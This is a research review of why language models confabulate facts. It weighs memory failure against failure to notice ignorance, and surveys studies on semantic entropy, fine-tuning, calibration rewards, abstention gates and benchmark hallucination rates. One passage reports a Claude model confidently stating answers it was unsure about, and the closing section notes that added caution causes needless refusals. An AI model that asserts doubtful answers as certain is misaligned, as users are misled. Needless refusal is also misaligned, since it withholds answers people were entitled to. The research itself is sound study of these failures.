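These experiments show that some models have limited access to their own states, though this access is unreliable and depends on post-training. Base models did no better than chance at detecting injected thoughts. Different abilities worked best at different layers, which suggests several mechanisms rather than one general monitor. None of the experiments tested whether a model can detect that information is missing. A model that notices an injected thought about bread might still not notice that it has no stored birthday for someone.

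### A fourth kind of error or a second stage?

A monitoring error doesn't supply content, so it can't explain why ChatGPT produced a title about boosting and online algorithms for Kalai's dissertation. The model's associations with Kalai's field probably explain that, which favours Hirstein's two-part account.

The term "monitoring error" is more useful if it covers only cases where the model lacked adequate grounds for its answer and either could have detected this or did detect it and answered anyway. If every false answer counted, the claim that confabulation is a monitoring error would be true by definition and would predict nothing.

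By that standard, some errors involve no failure of monitoring. A model that has learned from thousands of documents that people use only 10% of their brains has no gap to notice. The same is true of the most plausible falsehoods that Slocum and colleagues implanted, which even strict probes could not tell from facts. A check for ignorance can't catch these errors. It is also of limited use against errors like the one about the car wash, where the model has the facts but combines them badly. Checking the reasoning would help more there.

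Missing and unrecalled facts are different. If a model can't produce the right title, abstaining is the only way left to avoid an error. The rate of confabulation then depends on two quantities:

confabulation rate = (share of questions the model can't answer) × (share of those it answers anyway)

Suppose a model lacks the answers to 30% of questions and declines 60% of those. It confabulates on the other 40%, which is 12% of all questions. A model that lacks the answers to only 15% of questions but declines 20% of those also confabulates on 12%. So learning more facts may not reduce confabulation if it also makes the model less likely to decline questions it lacks the answers to.

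The term "second stage" can mislead about timing, though, because it suggests that an answer comes to mind and then passes or fails an inspection, as in Moscovitch's account of memory. In the models that Nguyen and colleagues studied, scores taken before the first token usually predicted whether the model would answer. In Claude's reply about Karpathy, familiarity may likewise have removed the default refusal before Claude came up with a famous paper to name. In such cases, the model may commit to answering before it has a specific answer.

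## What predicts when a model will confabulate?

When a model answers a question, it can give a false answer because it never stored the fact, or because it stored the fact but failed to produce it. The diagnoses predict different errors in these two cases, so several research groups have tried to distinguish the cases without examining the model's internals.

### Did the model have the answer?

*Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2024) tested three small models from the Gemma, Llama and Mistral families on trivia questions, asking each question six times. A model counted as knowing the answer if it was right all six times and as lacking it if it was never right. The researchers set aside questions that a model answered correctly only some of the time.

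They then repeated the known questions with different text around them. One version told the model to be accurate. Another described a weak student who only had to pass a test, and included typing errors. A third began with three questions and wrong answers, such as helium for the element with the symbol H. The models got 4–24% of the known questions wrong, depending on the model, the question set and the version. The wrong examples caused the most errors, but the models also missed 4–12% after being told to be accurate. In that version, Llama named the arctic fox as Greenland's national animal, although it had earlier correctly named the polar bear.

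A further instruction to give factual and precise answers corrected 9–51% of these errors, but only 0.8–3.2% of errors where the model had never been right.

An instruction to be accurate therefore preceded some of the errors and also corrected some of them. This suggests that almost any change to the prompt could change the answers. (Most of the altered prompts also had one worked example instead of three, which may have mattered as much as the wording.) If a model has been right six times and wrong once, any further change to the prompt will often restore the right answer. The difference in correction rates shows that the two groups of errors differ, but not that the instruction made the models more careful.

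Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues later tried to correct errors by changing the model's activations instead of the prompt (*HACK*, 2025). They took the average difference between its activations after right answers and after wrong ones, and added this difference while the model answered. This corrected 13–21% of errors on questions whose answers the model knew and 5–7% of errors on the others. The method supplies no facts, so the 5–7% probably includes answers that the model had stored but did not give in six attempts.

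The six-question test does not detect false testimony. A model that has thoroughly learned that people use 10% of their brains will be wrong all six times, and the test will count it as lacking the answer. On questions the test counts as known, the errors seem unlikely to come from a shared bad source. When Simhi and colleagues compared pairs of models on questions that both knew, both models missed only 10–36% of the questions that at least one of them missed.

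### Recoverable and persistent errors

Kim and colleagues use a much looser test, counting an error as recoverable if the model answers any equivalent version of the question correctly even once. They tested two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, on questions from SimpleQA and a similar set, TriviaQA. They tried up to 30 paraphrases of each question, several instructions and five sampling settings.

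Calling a recoverable error a "semantic illusion" compares it to the mistake people make when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. They answer "two", though they know it was Noah. The comparison fits in that rewording the question brings out what the person already knew. But the ark question contains a false name that people fail to notice. An ordinary trivia question contains no such error, so a model that answers one wrongly hasn't necessarily misread anything.

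The table breaks down the models' failures across ten paraphrases of each question. A question counts as "uncertain" if the model never answered it correctly but expressed doubt at least once.

| Instructions tried | Recoverable | Persistent | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three that asked only for a short answer | 62% | 36% | 2% |
| The same three, and one that invited "I don't know" | 64% | 4% | 32% |

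The invitation barely changed the share of recoverable errors, but it turned most of the persistent errors into admissions of doubt. We would expect this if the models had some sign of their ignorance and a low threshold for answering. The result is less impressive than it looks, though, because a single "I don't know" among dozens of attempts was enough to reclassify a question. The figures also cover only questions the models failed to answer correctly at first, so we can't tell how often the invitation would have made a model decline a question it could answer.

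Kim and colleagues also ran published methods for detecting and correcting hallucinations on these questions. Methods that rely on a model's uncertainty corrected about 30% of the recoverable errors they detected, but only 3.9% of the persistent ones without the invitation and 2.2% with it. The methods were given only the original question, so the labels did not directly determine the result. The labels may have influenced it indirectly, because an error counts as recoverable if some other attempt corrected it, and a method that makes the model answer again is in effect another attempt.

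### How many recoveries are lucky guesses?

One right answer among many attempts is weak evidence of knowledge. If a model picks at random from *m* equally likely answers, its chance of being right at least once in *n* independent attempts is:

P(at least one right) = 1 − (1 − 1/m)ⁿ

| Equally likely answers | 10 attempts | 30 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 89% | 99.9% |
| 10 | 65% | 96% |
| 50 | 18% | 45% |
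| 365 | 3% | 8% |

One trivia question in the experiments by Simhi and colleagues is which ocean contains the Java Trench. There are five oceans, so a model that knew nothing about the trench would very likely name the right one within ten independent guesses, and its error would count as recoverable. Ten guesses at a person's birthday would usually all be wrong, so that error would count as persistent. The division between recoverable and persistent errors may therefore partly reflect how many plausible answers a question has.

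Kim and colleagues checked that their paraphrases did not give away the answers, but the models could still have guessed some correctly by luck. On the median recoverable question, Gemma answered 17% of the paraphrases correctly (about five out of 30) and Llama 13% (about four). Choosing at random among six to eight answers would give the same rates. Choosing at random among 50 would very rarely do so well, so on questions with many possible answers the models probably knew at least enough to rule some out.

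Some evidence suggests that small models seldom guess at random. In the six-attempt tests reported in *HACK*, models were right on some attempts and wrong on others for only 3.4–5.3% of questions. Random guessing among five possible answers, such as the five oceans, would produce mixed results on about 74% of questions. But those tests repeated the same wording at a fairly low temperature, which makes a model tend to repeat its most likely answer. A paraphrase can change which answer is most likely, even at a low temperature.

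Calderon and colleagues give another reason for caution about rewording. They compared questions that closely followed the wording of a Wikipedia article with more natural versions, and found no significant difference in performance across 104 statistical tests on 13 models. If rewording worked by matching the form in which a model had learned the fact, the versions closer to the source should have done better. Both findings could be right, since individual answers can flip in either direction while the average stays the same. In that case, many recovered answers would be more like fresh draws than memories brought back by a cue.

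The three tests of knowledge therefore measure different things:

| Study | The model has the answer if | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Simhi and colleagues | It is right in all six attempts | Leaves out facts that it recalls only sometimes |
| Kim and colleagues | It is right in any attempt | Counts lucky guesses |
| Calderon and colleagues | It is right in more than half of its gradable attempts when given the passage leading up to the fact | The passage may help it work out the answer |

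The 62% is best read as an upper limit on the share of errors where the model had the answer but failed to give it, at least for the rewordings tried. The 36% is likewise an upper limit on the share where the model could not produce the answer, because further attempts might succeed. Both figures come from small models, and larger ones store more. Calderon and colleagues found that the share of facts a model had not stored and could not work out fell from 85% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 23% in the largest.

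### Rare facts

If the memory diagnosis is right, models should do worst on facts that seldom appear in their training text. Developers rarely publish that text, so researchers have to estimate how often a fact appears in it. *Dreaming Up Authors* (2026) asked models to say who wrote various academic papers and used each paper's citation count as the estimate, after checking that the counts rose with the number of search results and with the number of times a title appeared in a large text collection. Models invented authors less often for papers with more citations, and this held across models and academic disciplines.

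*Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026) found almost no relationship between how common a medical concept is and how often models invented a code when asked for its code number. The correlation was only −0.04, with each concept's frequency estimated from 100,000 hospital discharge summaries.

This may be only an apparent exception. Doctors often write about heart attacks, but presumably seldom write the code number beside the words, so the concept can be common while the fact that links it to its number is rare. The frequency of the whole fact should matter, as in the result by Kalai and colleagues that facts seen only once set a floor on errors. For similar reasons, a person's fame can be a misleading measure, and Hu and colleagues found that models mixed up two scientists less often when one was extremely famous.

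A link between confabulation and how rare a fact is fits several diagnoses, because the model may not have stored a rare fact, may struggle to recall it or may guess badly. Calderon and colleagues separate the first two possibilities by comparing facts from the least-viewed and most-viewed fifths of their Wikipedia pages. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones. Without reasoning, it could recall 63.3% of the stored rare facts and 84.6% of the stored popular ones. The difference in recall was about four times the difference in storage.

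Reversed questions show the same pattern. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its stored facts when the question followed the order of the source text, but 74% when the question reversed that order. Reversed questions were no harder than direct ones when the models could pick the answer from a list, so the models could identify the answer but had trouble producing it.

Bad testimony does not easily explain these results, because the models had learned the truth. Misreading the question is also unlikely, because the models understood the same question well enough to pick the right answer from a list. Bad inference seems unlikely too, since the facts require only one step. Reasoning recovered about half of the stored facts that models did not directly know, but only 5–20% of the facts they had not stored. We would expect a smaller gap if reasoning mainly helped models work out answers, although the models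 may also have lacked the related facts needed to work out some of the facts they had not stored.

### Familiar names without facts

The monitoring diagnosis predicts, more specifically, that models should confabulate when a subject seems familiar but the requested fact is missing. In *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, Li and Shi (2026) show how often a model might face this situation. They asked 36 models to describe 4,685 people and things, and counted a model as recognising one only if it stated a specific true fact that the question had not given away. Nearly every model recognised well-known machine learning methods, but only about one in eight recognised a typical gold medallist from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Models often recognised a famous piece of work but not the people who created it.

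They also showed models from three companies pairs of names and asked which they recognised better. A model's choices tended to follow how widely the 36 models recognised each name (a correlation of about 0.6), but had almost no correlation with the model's own record of producing facts. That comparison covered names the model had shown it knew, so that record may have varied little. The models almost never preferred an invented name to one they knew.

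General fame looks like a poor gauge of what a model knows. A model that relies on it will rightly decline to describe someone who does not exist, but will wrongly expect to know the details of someone whose name it has often seen. Claude's answers about Karpathy and Batson fit this pattern. But Li and Shi measured what models said about their own recognition, and a familiarity feature inside the model might track its knowledge better.

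Familiarity also has two opposing effects on errors. A model usually stores more facts about a familiar subject, which makes errors rarer. But when a fact is missing, familiarity makes the model less likely to decline to answer. The first effect can mask the second in a simple correlation between a subject's fame and the model's error rate.

### Questions that have an easy kind of answer

The type of fact also matters, even when the model can't know anything about the subject. In *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) invented subjects for 15 relations, such as the country a landmark is in or the chief executive of a company. They asked four small models 200 questions about each relation. Since the subjects don't exist, any definite answer is a confabulation. For instance, a model answered the United States when asked which country Tedoso Hall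 is in.

The researchers suspected that models confabulate more when one rule leads from any subject to its answer. They call such a relation linear, and describe the rule as:

ô = W s + b

Here *s* is the list of activations for a subject, such as the Eiffel Tower, and *ô* is the predicted list for the answer, France. The weights *W* and the constants *b* stay the same for every landmark. Lu and colleagues fitted them to three-quarters of a set of real subjects and answers, then tested them on the rest:

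Δcos = average of [cos(ô, o) − cos(s, o)]

In this formula, *o* is the actual list of activations for the right answer, and cos compares the directions of two lists. It equals 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated. A high score means the rule gets much closer to the answer than the subject's own activations are. The score was 0.94 for the country of a landmark and 0.92 for the constellation of a star, but 0.69 for a person's father and 0.62 for a company's chief executive.

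The models answered more often, instead of declining, when a relation's score was higher. The correlation ranged from 0.58 to 0.84 across the four models, and was also 0.58 for a much larger model with 123 billion weights. It remained after the researchers controlled for question length and for how much the invented names looked like real ones.

They found a related pattern in wrong answers about real subjects. On linear relations, the models' wrong answers were more often real things of the right kind, such as Nike as the developer of a fitting for camera flashes. On other relations, they were more often made up, such as a father called Salomon for the violinist Yehudi Menuhin. When the models answered, they were also more accurate on linear relations. A rule that makes answers easy to produce seems to help when the model has learned the fact but do harm otherwise.

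Linearity may not be the cause. There are only about 200 countries, and the United States is always a fair guess, whereas a chief executive could have almost any name. Lu and colleagues found that linearity still helped predict confabulation after they controlled for how concentrated the answers were, but they acknowledge that they can't fully separate the two explanations. With only 15 relations, a few unusual ones could also be driving the result, although it held when they left out each relation in turn.

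Failed recall can't explain these errors, because there was nothing to recall. They are consistent with guessing from similar cases, and also with a monitoring error in which a plausible candidate comes so easily that the model does not decline to answer. But linearity would be a poor guide to the invented thesis titles. A thesis title is surely more like a chief executive's name than a constellation, yet three models readily invented titles.

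### Disagreement between answers

Asking a model the same question repeatedly can reveal doubt that no single answer expresses. Farquhar and colleagues measure this with semantic entropy, which they calculate in three steps:

1. They sample ten answers to the question at a temperature of 1.
2. They group answers that mean the same thing. Two answers go in the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question, which a second language model judges. "Paris" and "It's Paris" therefore count as one answer to a question about the capital of France.
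3. They add up the probabilities of the answers in each group, rescale the totals so that they sum to 1, and calculate the entropy:

SE = −Σ P(c) ln P(c)

*P(c)* is the probability of a group *c*, and the sum runs over all the groups. If a developer does not reveal the probabilities, the share of answers in each group can be used instead, with similar results. If six of ten answers name KRAS G12C as the target of sotorasib and four name G12D, the semantic entropy is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4), or about 0.67. It would be 0 if all ten answers agreed and about 2.3 if all ten differed. DeepSeek-V3's three different dates for Kalai's birthday give about 1.1, the highest possible value for three answers.

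Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy predicted which answers were wrong with an average AUROC of 0.79. Entropy calculated without grouping the answers by meaning scored 0.69, and asking the model whether its own answer was true scored 0.70. Semantic entropy depends on sensible grouping. It wrongly flagged an answer about the launch of a television service because some sampled answers gave the full date and others only the year.

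Disagreement among a model's answers is evidence that it hasn't learned a falsehood, but agreement is weaker evidence that it has. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) looked at questions that a model had always answered correctly until they changed the surrounding prompt, for example by adding a child's request for help with a school project. Of the wrong answers, 10–40% were above the certainty threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. These confident errors recurred across different prompts more often than chance would predict, and some had low semantic entropy. So a model can repeat a wrong answer confidently even though it has learned the right one.

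Kim and colleagues also found that detectors that rely on uncertainty missed about a third of both recoverable and persistent errors when the model was not invited to admit ignorance. They missed half of the persistent errors that remained after the invitation. They gave their highest scores to responses in the uncertain group, where the model would already admit doubt under some condition. A detector can therefore do well on a test by flagging doubts that an invitation would have revealed. Detectors that read a model's activations were better at finding persistent errors than those that relied on its wording.

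Work on semantic entropy suggests that a model's probabilities often contain a sign of a gap in its knowledge, although the sign isn't visible in any single answer. This supports the monitoring diagnosis, but the researchers had to collect ten answers to detect the sign, so the model may not be able to use it while writing the first.

### Scoring the diagnoses

The table compares these results, and relevant earlier ones, with what each diagnosis predicts about when errors occur and what is visible inside the model. A result discriminates between the diagnoses if one predicts it and its rivals would not have.

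| Diagnosis | Prediction | Result | Score | Does the result discriminate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptual error | Lookalike names and odd forms of input cause errors | True of altered pictures and letter counts, but the Bielik models invented facts about names that their activations marked as unfamiliar | Fails for most invented facts | Yes, against this diagnosis |
| Inferential error | The model errs although it gets each premise right separately | True of many questions about similar scientists, but supplying the facts nearly eliminated the errors | Partly holds | No, failed recall fits too |
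| Testimonial error, model as hearer | The same false answer recurs across rewordings | True of myths and implanted claims, but not of invented birthdays | Holds for learned falsehoods | Mostly, though some errors on known facts also recur |
| Testimonial error, model as speaker | Errors are rarer where hedging is acceptable | Inviting "I don't know" cut persistent errors from 36% to 4% of failures | Holds | No, monitoring fits too |
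| Memory error | Rare facts cause errors | True of paper authors and Wikipedia facts, with medical codes a doubtful exception | Mostly holds | No, guessing and monitoring fit too |
| Memory error | A trace of the right answer survives | Models recognised answers in a list that they could not produce | Holds for stored facts | Yes, in favour of failed recall |
| Monitoring error | Errors occur when a subject is familiar but the fact is missing | The Karpathy answer fits, and models judge their own recognition by general fame | Partly holds | Yes, but there are few direct tests |
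| Monitoring error | A sign of ignorance exists but has too little influence | Resampled answers often disagree although each one sounds definite | Holds | Only against learned falsehoods |

The memory and monitoring accounts best predict confabulation on short factual questions, but most of their correct predictions are the same, partly because the same error often involves failures of both. The frequency of a fact should mainly predict whether the answer is missing from the model's memory, while familiarity and the type of relation should mainly predict whether the model declines to answer.

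We can tell the two influences apart by asking about people of varying fame. Suppose a model lacks 90% of the requested facts about obscure people, 50% about moderately known people and 10% about famous ones. If it always answers, its confabulation rate falls steadily with fame, from 90% to 50% to 10%. But if familiarity controls whether it declines, it might answer only 20% of the questions it has no answer to about obscure people, 60% about moderately known people and 90% about famous ones. It would then confabulate on 18%, 30% and 9% of all questions, with the highest rate for moderately known people. The Bielik models, which almost never decline, should show the steady fall. Gemma-4-12B, which declines much more often for unfamiliar athletes than for famous ones, is more likely to show a peak in the middle.

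## Which mitigations work, and what do they show about the error?

A remedy that works can show what went wrong, but some remedies work whatever the cause. Water puts out a fire whether a match or a faulty wire started it, so an investigator can't tell which it was from the fact that water worked.

How far a success favours diagnosis A over diagnosis B depends on a ratio:

P(remedy works | A) / P(remedy works | B)

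Suppose a document that states the answer corrects 95% of a model's errors about facts it stored but failed to recall, and 95% of its errors about facts it never stored. The rates are equal, so a correction doesn't help us tell which kind of error the model made. If a hint corrects 50% of the recall failures but only 5% of the errors about facts the model never stored, a correction is ten times as likely after a recall failure, and is good evidence that the model had stored the fact. A remedy is therefore more informative about the cause of an error if it fails on one kind of error more often than the other.

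### Retrieval

Retrieval gives the model new testimony, and it often works whatever caused the error. In the test by Hu and colleagues, for instance, supplying profiles of the two scientists nearly eliminated the errors.

Models differ much more when the document they need is missing. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026) tested 14 models, nearly all of which could read an answer off a supplied document. They then asked the models 3,000 questions that they had little or no chance of answering, about invented things, events after the models' training, very obscure facts, and values missing from a supplied document. The models scored from 0.31 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines restraint with calibration. Models with more restraint were not reliably better calibrated, although 14 models are too few to be sure.

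Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, tested what happens when retrieval brings back the wrong material. GPT-4o-mini answered all ten questions correctly when the supplied text contained the answer. When the text was on the right topic but lacked the answer, the model still answered three questions out of ten. When two sources contradicted each other, it answered all ten questions instead of declining. (Hintsanen counted only declining as correct, although reporting both answers might be more useful.)

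We can learn more from these failures than from the successes. If a model adopts one of two contradictory sources without comment, the error is in how it handles testimony, since the prompt contained everything it needed to notice the conflict. If it answers a question from a text that doesn't contain the answer, it has failed to notice that the answer is missing, or to act on it, which is a monitoring error.

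Retrieval also lets a model cite its sources, as it should if the speaker diagnosis is right. In *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)*, Müller, Steiger and colleagues (2026) warn that a citation is easier to display than to verify, so it may increase trust more than reliability. They also review earlier work and conclude that retrieval reduces hallucination but does not eliminate it.

### Changing the training data

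Developers can remove falsehoods from training text so that models don't repeat them. This should help with myths but not with invented birthdays, because the minimum error rate that Kalai and colleagues derived applies even to error-free text.

True training data can also cause confabulation. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2-S model on facts such as where a place is or who founded an organisation. They collected 170 answers to each question from the model, using varied prompts, and called a fact unknown if none was right. They then varied the share of unknown facts in the training set while keeping its size the same.

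The model learned the unknown facts slowly, and as it did so it got worse at answering questions about other facts. A simple equation describes the trade-off well:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known facts learned / N) − 8.3 × (unknown facts learned / N)

Here *N* is the number of training examples, and accuracy is the percentage of separate test questions the model gets right. If half of the examples are unknown, a model should score about 40.6% when it has learned only the known half, and about 36.4% once it has learned the unknown half as well.

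The damage was greatest when every training example contained an unknown fact. After 50 passes through such a set, the model correctly answered only 55.8% of questions about the facts it had previously recalled most reliably. It correctly answered 95.6% of these questions when the researchers stopped training at the point where accuracy on a separate set of questions peaked. Leaving out the unknown facts also prevented most of the damage.

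A common explanation was that such training teaches a model to answer whether or not it knows, which would make the resulting errors monitoring errors. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) tests this explanation against two others: that the model runs out of room for facts, and that new facts interfere with similar old ones.

Researchers trained a small Qwen model to assign invented places to real countries. Some places had names made from pieces of real ones, such as Bergadena (from Bergamo and Pasadena), and others had random codes. If training harms a model's existing knowledge by teaching it a general habit of answering, both kinds of name should do equal harm, and if the model is running out of room, the harm should depend on the number of facts. But after a million new facts, accuracy on facts the model had known fell by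 39 percentage points with the realistic names and by at most 4 with the codes. In a smaller test with 10,000 facts, the researchers gradually made the codes look more like names, and the drop grew from 2.1 points to 3.8, 7.2 and 10.3.

Kaplan and colleagues explain this by treating the model's store of facts as a memory in which similar subjects share space:

change in an old answer's score = (push from the new answer) × (overlap between the two subjects)

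Training a model on "Bergadena is in Greece" also makes it more likely to place Milan in Greece, because the model's activations for the two names are similar. The activations for a random code overlap less with those for Milan, so training the model on the code's country does little harm to what it knows about Milan.

Their remedy, self-distillation, follows from this. They saved a copy of the model once it had learned the question format, then continued training with a penalty for moving the model's output probabilities away from the copy's. In their main experiment, which used real facts, this reduced the loss of old knowledge from about 15 points to 2, and the model learned the new facts almost as well as without the penalty. Penalising changes to the weights instead was much less effective.

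This is good evidence that the errors come from damaged memory, but it does not rule out a habit of answering. The same training might also make a model more likely to answer when it does not know the answer. These experiments did not test that, because every question concerned a fact the model had known well.

Fine-tuning can also improve recall. Gekhman and colleagues trained one version of their model only on facts that it had recalled some of the time. This version correctly answered 69.9% of test questions about other facts of this kind, compared with 60.1% for a version trained on the best-known facts. On unknown facts, the two versions scored 1.0% and 0.6% respectively. The training improved recall of facts the model partly remembered but barely helped with facts it didn't know, as the memory diagnosis predicts.

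### Rewarding honest confidence

If models fail to act on signs of their own ignorance, training should reward them for doing so. Kalai and colleagues propose deducting points for wrong answers. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model state its confidence along with its answer, and use this reward:

R = c − (q − c)²

Here *c* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and *q* is the stated confidence, from 0 to 1. At a confidence of 0.9, a right answer scores 1 − 0.01 = 0.99 and a wrong answer scores 0 − 0.81 = −0.81.

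To see why honesty pays, suppose an answer has a probability *p* of being right. Its average reward is:

p × [1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p) × q² = p² − (q − p)²

The last term is zero when the stated confidence equals the true probability, and any other confidence lowers the reward. The table gives the average reward for three answers at different levels of stated confidence.

| Chance of being right | States 10% | States 60% | States 90% | States 100% |
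|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | **0.01** | −0.24 | −0.63 | −0.80 |
| 60% | 0.11 | **0.36** | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| 90% | 0.17 | 0.72 | **0.81** | 0.80 |

With honest confidence the average reward is *p*², which rises with *p*, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. The squared-error penalty alone would not have this property, because a model could get the best possible score, zero, by giving an answer certain to be wrong and stating a confidence of 0.

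Replacing the squared error with a logarithmic penalty causes a similar problem, even if the model still gets a point for being right. An honest answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn 0.5 + ln 0.5, or about −0.19, on average, which is less than the 0 earned by a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0.

Under this reward, a model that knows nothing about someone's birthday can still name a date instead of abstaining, but it should state a confidence of about 0.3%. The date would probably be wrong, but it would not be a confabulation, because the user could see that it was a guess.

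Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions that each required information from two paragraphs, and left out one or both paragraphs in two-thirds of the prompts. The table also shows results on six other sets of questions. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. "Analysis" means the model wrote out its reasons for uncertainty before stating its confidence.

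| Training | Accuracy, same kind of question | Calibration error, same kind | Accuracy, other sets | Calibration error, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond pretraining | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward for right answers only, with analysis | 62.3% | 0.34 | 52.6% | 0.39 |
| Calibration reward, without analysis | 61.7% | 0.09 | 56.5% | 0.26 |
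| Calibration reward, with analysis | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

On the kind of question used in training, the calibration reward greatly reduced overconfidence, while accuracy was about the same as with the ordinary reward. So it doesn't seem to have worked by supplying facts or improving the model's reasoning about the questions. The monitoring diagnosis predicts this selective effect.

Comparing the rows with and without analysis tests the rival view that overconfidence comes from careless reasoning. Checking its own uncertainty step by step helped the ordinary model only slightly, reducing calibration error from 0.37 to 0.34. The calibration reward reduced the error much more, even when the researchers told the model to skip the analysis. A defender of the inferential diagnosis could reply that the ordinary model had no training in this kind of checking and may have done it badly.

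The probabilities the ordinary model gave to the words of its answers also contained information about its errors that was missing from its stated confidence. The probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.72, but stated confidence scored 0.50, no better than guessing. After training with the calibration reward, stated confidence scored 0.69. On the other question sets, the ordinary model's probabilities scored only 0.60 and the retrained model's stated confidence scored 0.68, so training may also have improved the model's underlying information about its errors.

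The retrained model was still poorly calibrated on unfamiliar kinds of questions, and it sometimes gave high confidence to answers that contradicted each other.

### Blocking answers that lack support

Developers can also add a check outside the model. Hintsanen combined an instruction to abstain when the evidence was insufficient with a separate program, or gate, that blocks weakly supported answers. The gate calculates a "support deficit":

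S = 1 − (A + P + C)/3

*A* is the share of three sampled answers that agree, and *P* is how similar the answer stays when the question is reworded. *C* is the share of the answer's main words that appear in the supplied text. The gate blocks any answer with a deficit above 0.55. The combined system declines to answer if the model declines or the gate blocks the answer.

| GPT-4o-mini, ten questions of each type | No safeguard | Instruction | Gate | Both |
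|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answered although the sources conflicted | 100% | 0% | 70% | 0% |
| Answered from a related text that lacked the answer | 30% | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| Answered without evidence when pressed for a confident reply | 50% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Declined a question that the text answered | 0% | 10% | 0% | 10% |

With three older OpenAI models, the combined system was right on 96–98% of the 50 questions. But for GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o, the instruction alone did just as well. Adding the gate helped only GPT-3.5-turbo, whose rate of unsupported answers fell from 6% to 4%, a difference of one question.

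The gate had a larger effect on GPT-3.5-turbo in a second test, on 100 TruthfulQA questions with no supporting text. The model declined 62 of them when instructed to abstain and all 100 with the gate. However, Hintsanen counted every answer as a hallucination, even true ones. The test therefore shows that the gate can stop a model from answering, but not that it can distinguish false answers from true ones.

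The gate's failures are more useful for diagnosing the error. When sources conflicted, the model usually picked one and consistently repeated that source's answer, using words from the text. Even with the lowest values Hintsanen reports for these cases, the deficit is 1 − (0.67 + 0.46 + 0.26)/3, or about 0.54, which is just low enough to pass. A consistency check can catch a model that has no settled answer, but it is likely to miss one that has accepted an answer from a source. This supports treating guesses and errors of testimony as separate problems, although the evidence covers only ten questions of each type.

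### How often do current models confabulate?

The rates for current models depend heavily on what the tester counts. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, from the AI comparison firm Artificial Analysis, tests factual recall in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get right. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so declining to answer does not lower it.

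The table includes some figures that the firm does not state directly, calculated using these definitions. Version 1.1, introduced in October 2026, dropped questions that had become too easy, so most models score lower on it than on version 1.

| Model | Version | Right answers | Wrong answers | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 | 65.4% | 22.0% | 63.6% | 43 |
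| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 | 67.2% | 23.8% | 72.6% | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1.1 | 79% | about 12% | about 57% | 67 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1.1 | at most about 65% | at most about 4% | 4% | at most 64 |

Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy and net score of the models tested, but when it doesn't give the right answer, it gives a wrong one more than half the time. Gemini 4 Carbon rarely gives a wrong answer in that situation, so it has the lowest hallucination rate. Its accuracy must be limited, however, because high accuracy with so few wrong answers would have given it one of the top three net scores, and Fable 5.2 holds all three at different settings.

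A model can have a low hallucination rate without knowing much. The third-lowest rate, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, and a model that declined every question would score 0%. A model can also be highly accurate while declining few questions. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Fable 5.1 attempted 93.4% of the questions in version 1, compared with 87.8% for Claude Opus 5. Fable 5.1 gave more right answers than Fable 5 but also more wrong ones, and the two changes cancelled out in the net score.

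Anthropic reports a similar change in Claude Mythos 5.1, which abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave both more correct answers and more wrong ones. During internal use of Opus 5, Anthropic also found "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently stated answers it was unsure about. The model seems to have had some sign of doubt in these cases and answered confidently anyway, so better detection of ignorance would not have been enough to prevent the error.

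OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, an earlier version of GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 44 on version 1 of the test, one point above Fable 5.1, according to Artificial Analysis. OpenAI's own figures are very different. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave a hallucination rate of 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra in its launch announcement, then changed it to 2% later that day. OpenAI also lowered the figure for the model's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 12.2% to 9.4%. The company said it had made fixes so that the numbers would be its best estimate of how the available models perform.

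Such figures are comparable only if the questions and the counting method are the same. Fable 5.2, for example, gives wrong answers to about 12% of all questions, which is 57% of the questions it doesn't get right. AA-Omniscience tests recall, so its results are also little help in estimating how often these models err when they can search the web.

Models have improved quickly. In November 2025, even the best models had net scores only slightly above zero (Artificial Analysis, 2025). A model can raise its score by learning and recalling more facts or by declining more often when it lacks the answer. A lower rate of wrong answers doesn't show which happened, so it is weak evidence for either the memory or the monitoring diagnosis.

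### What suppressing errors costs

Making a model more cautious can lead it to decline questions it could answer. With Hintsanen's instruction, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini each declined one of the ten questions whose answers were in the supplied text. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, amplifying the components that promote abstention also raised needless refusals by 9.5 percentage points.

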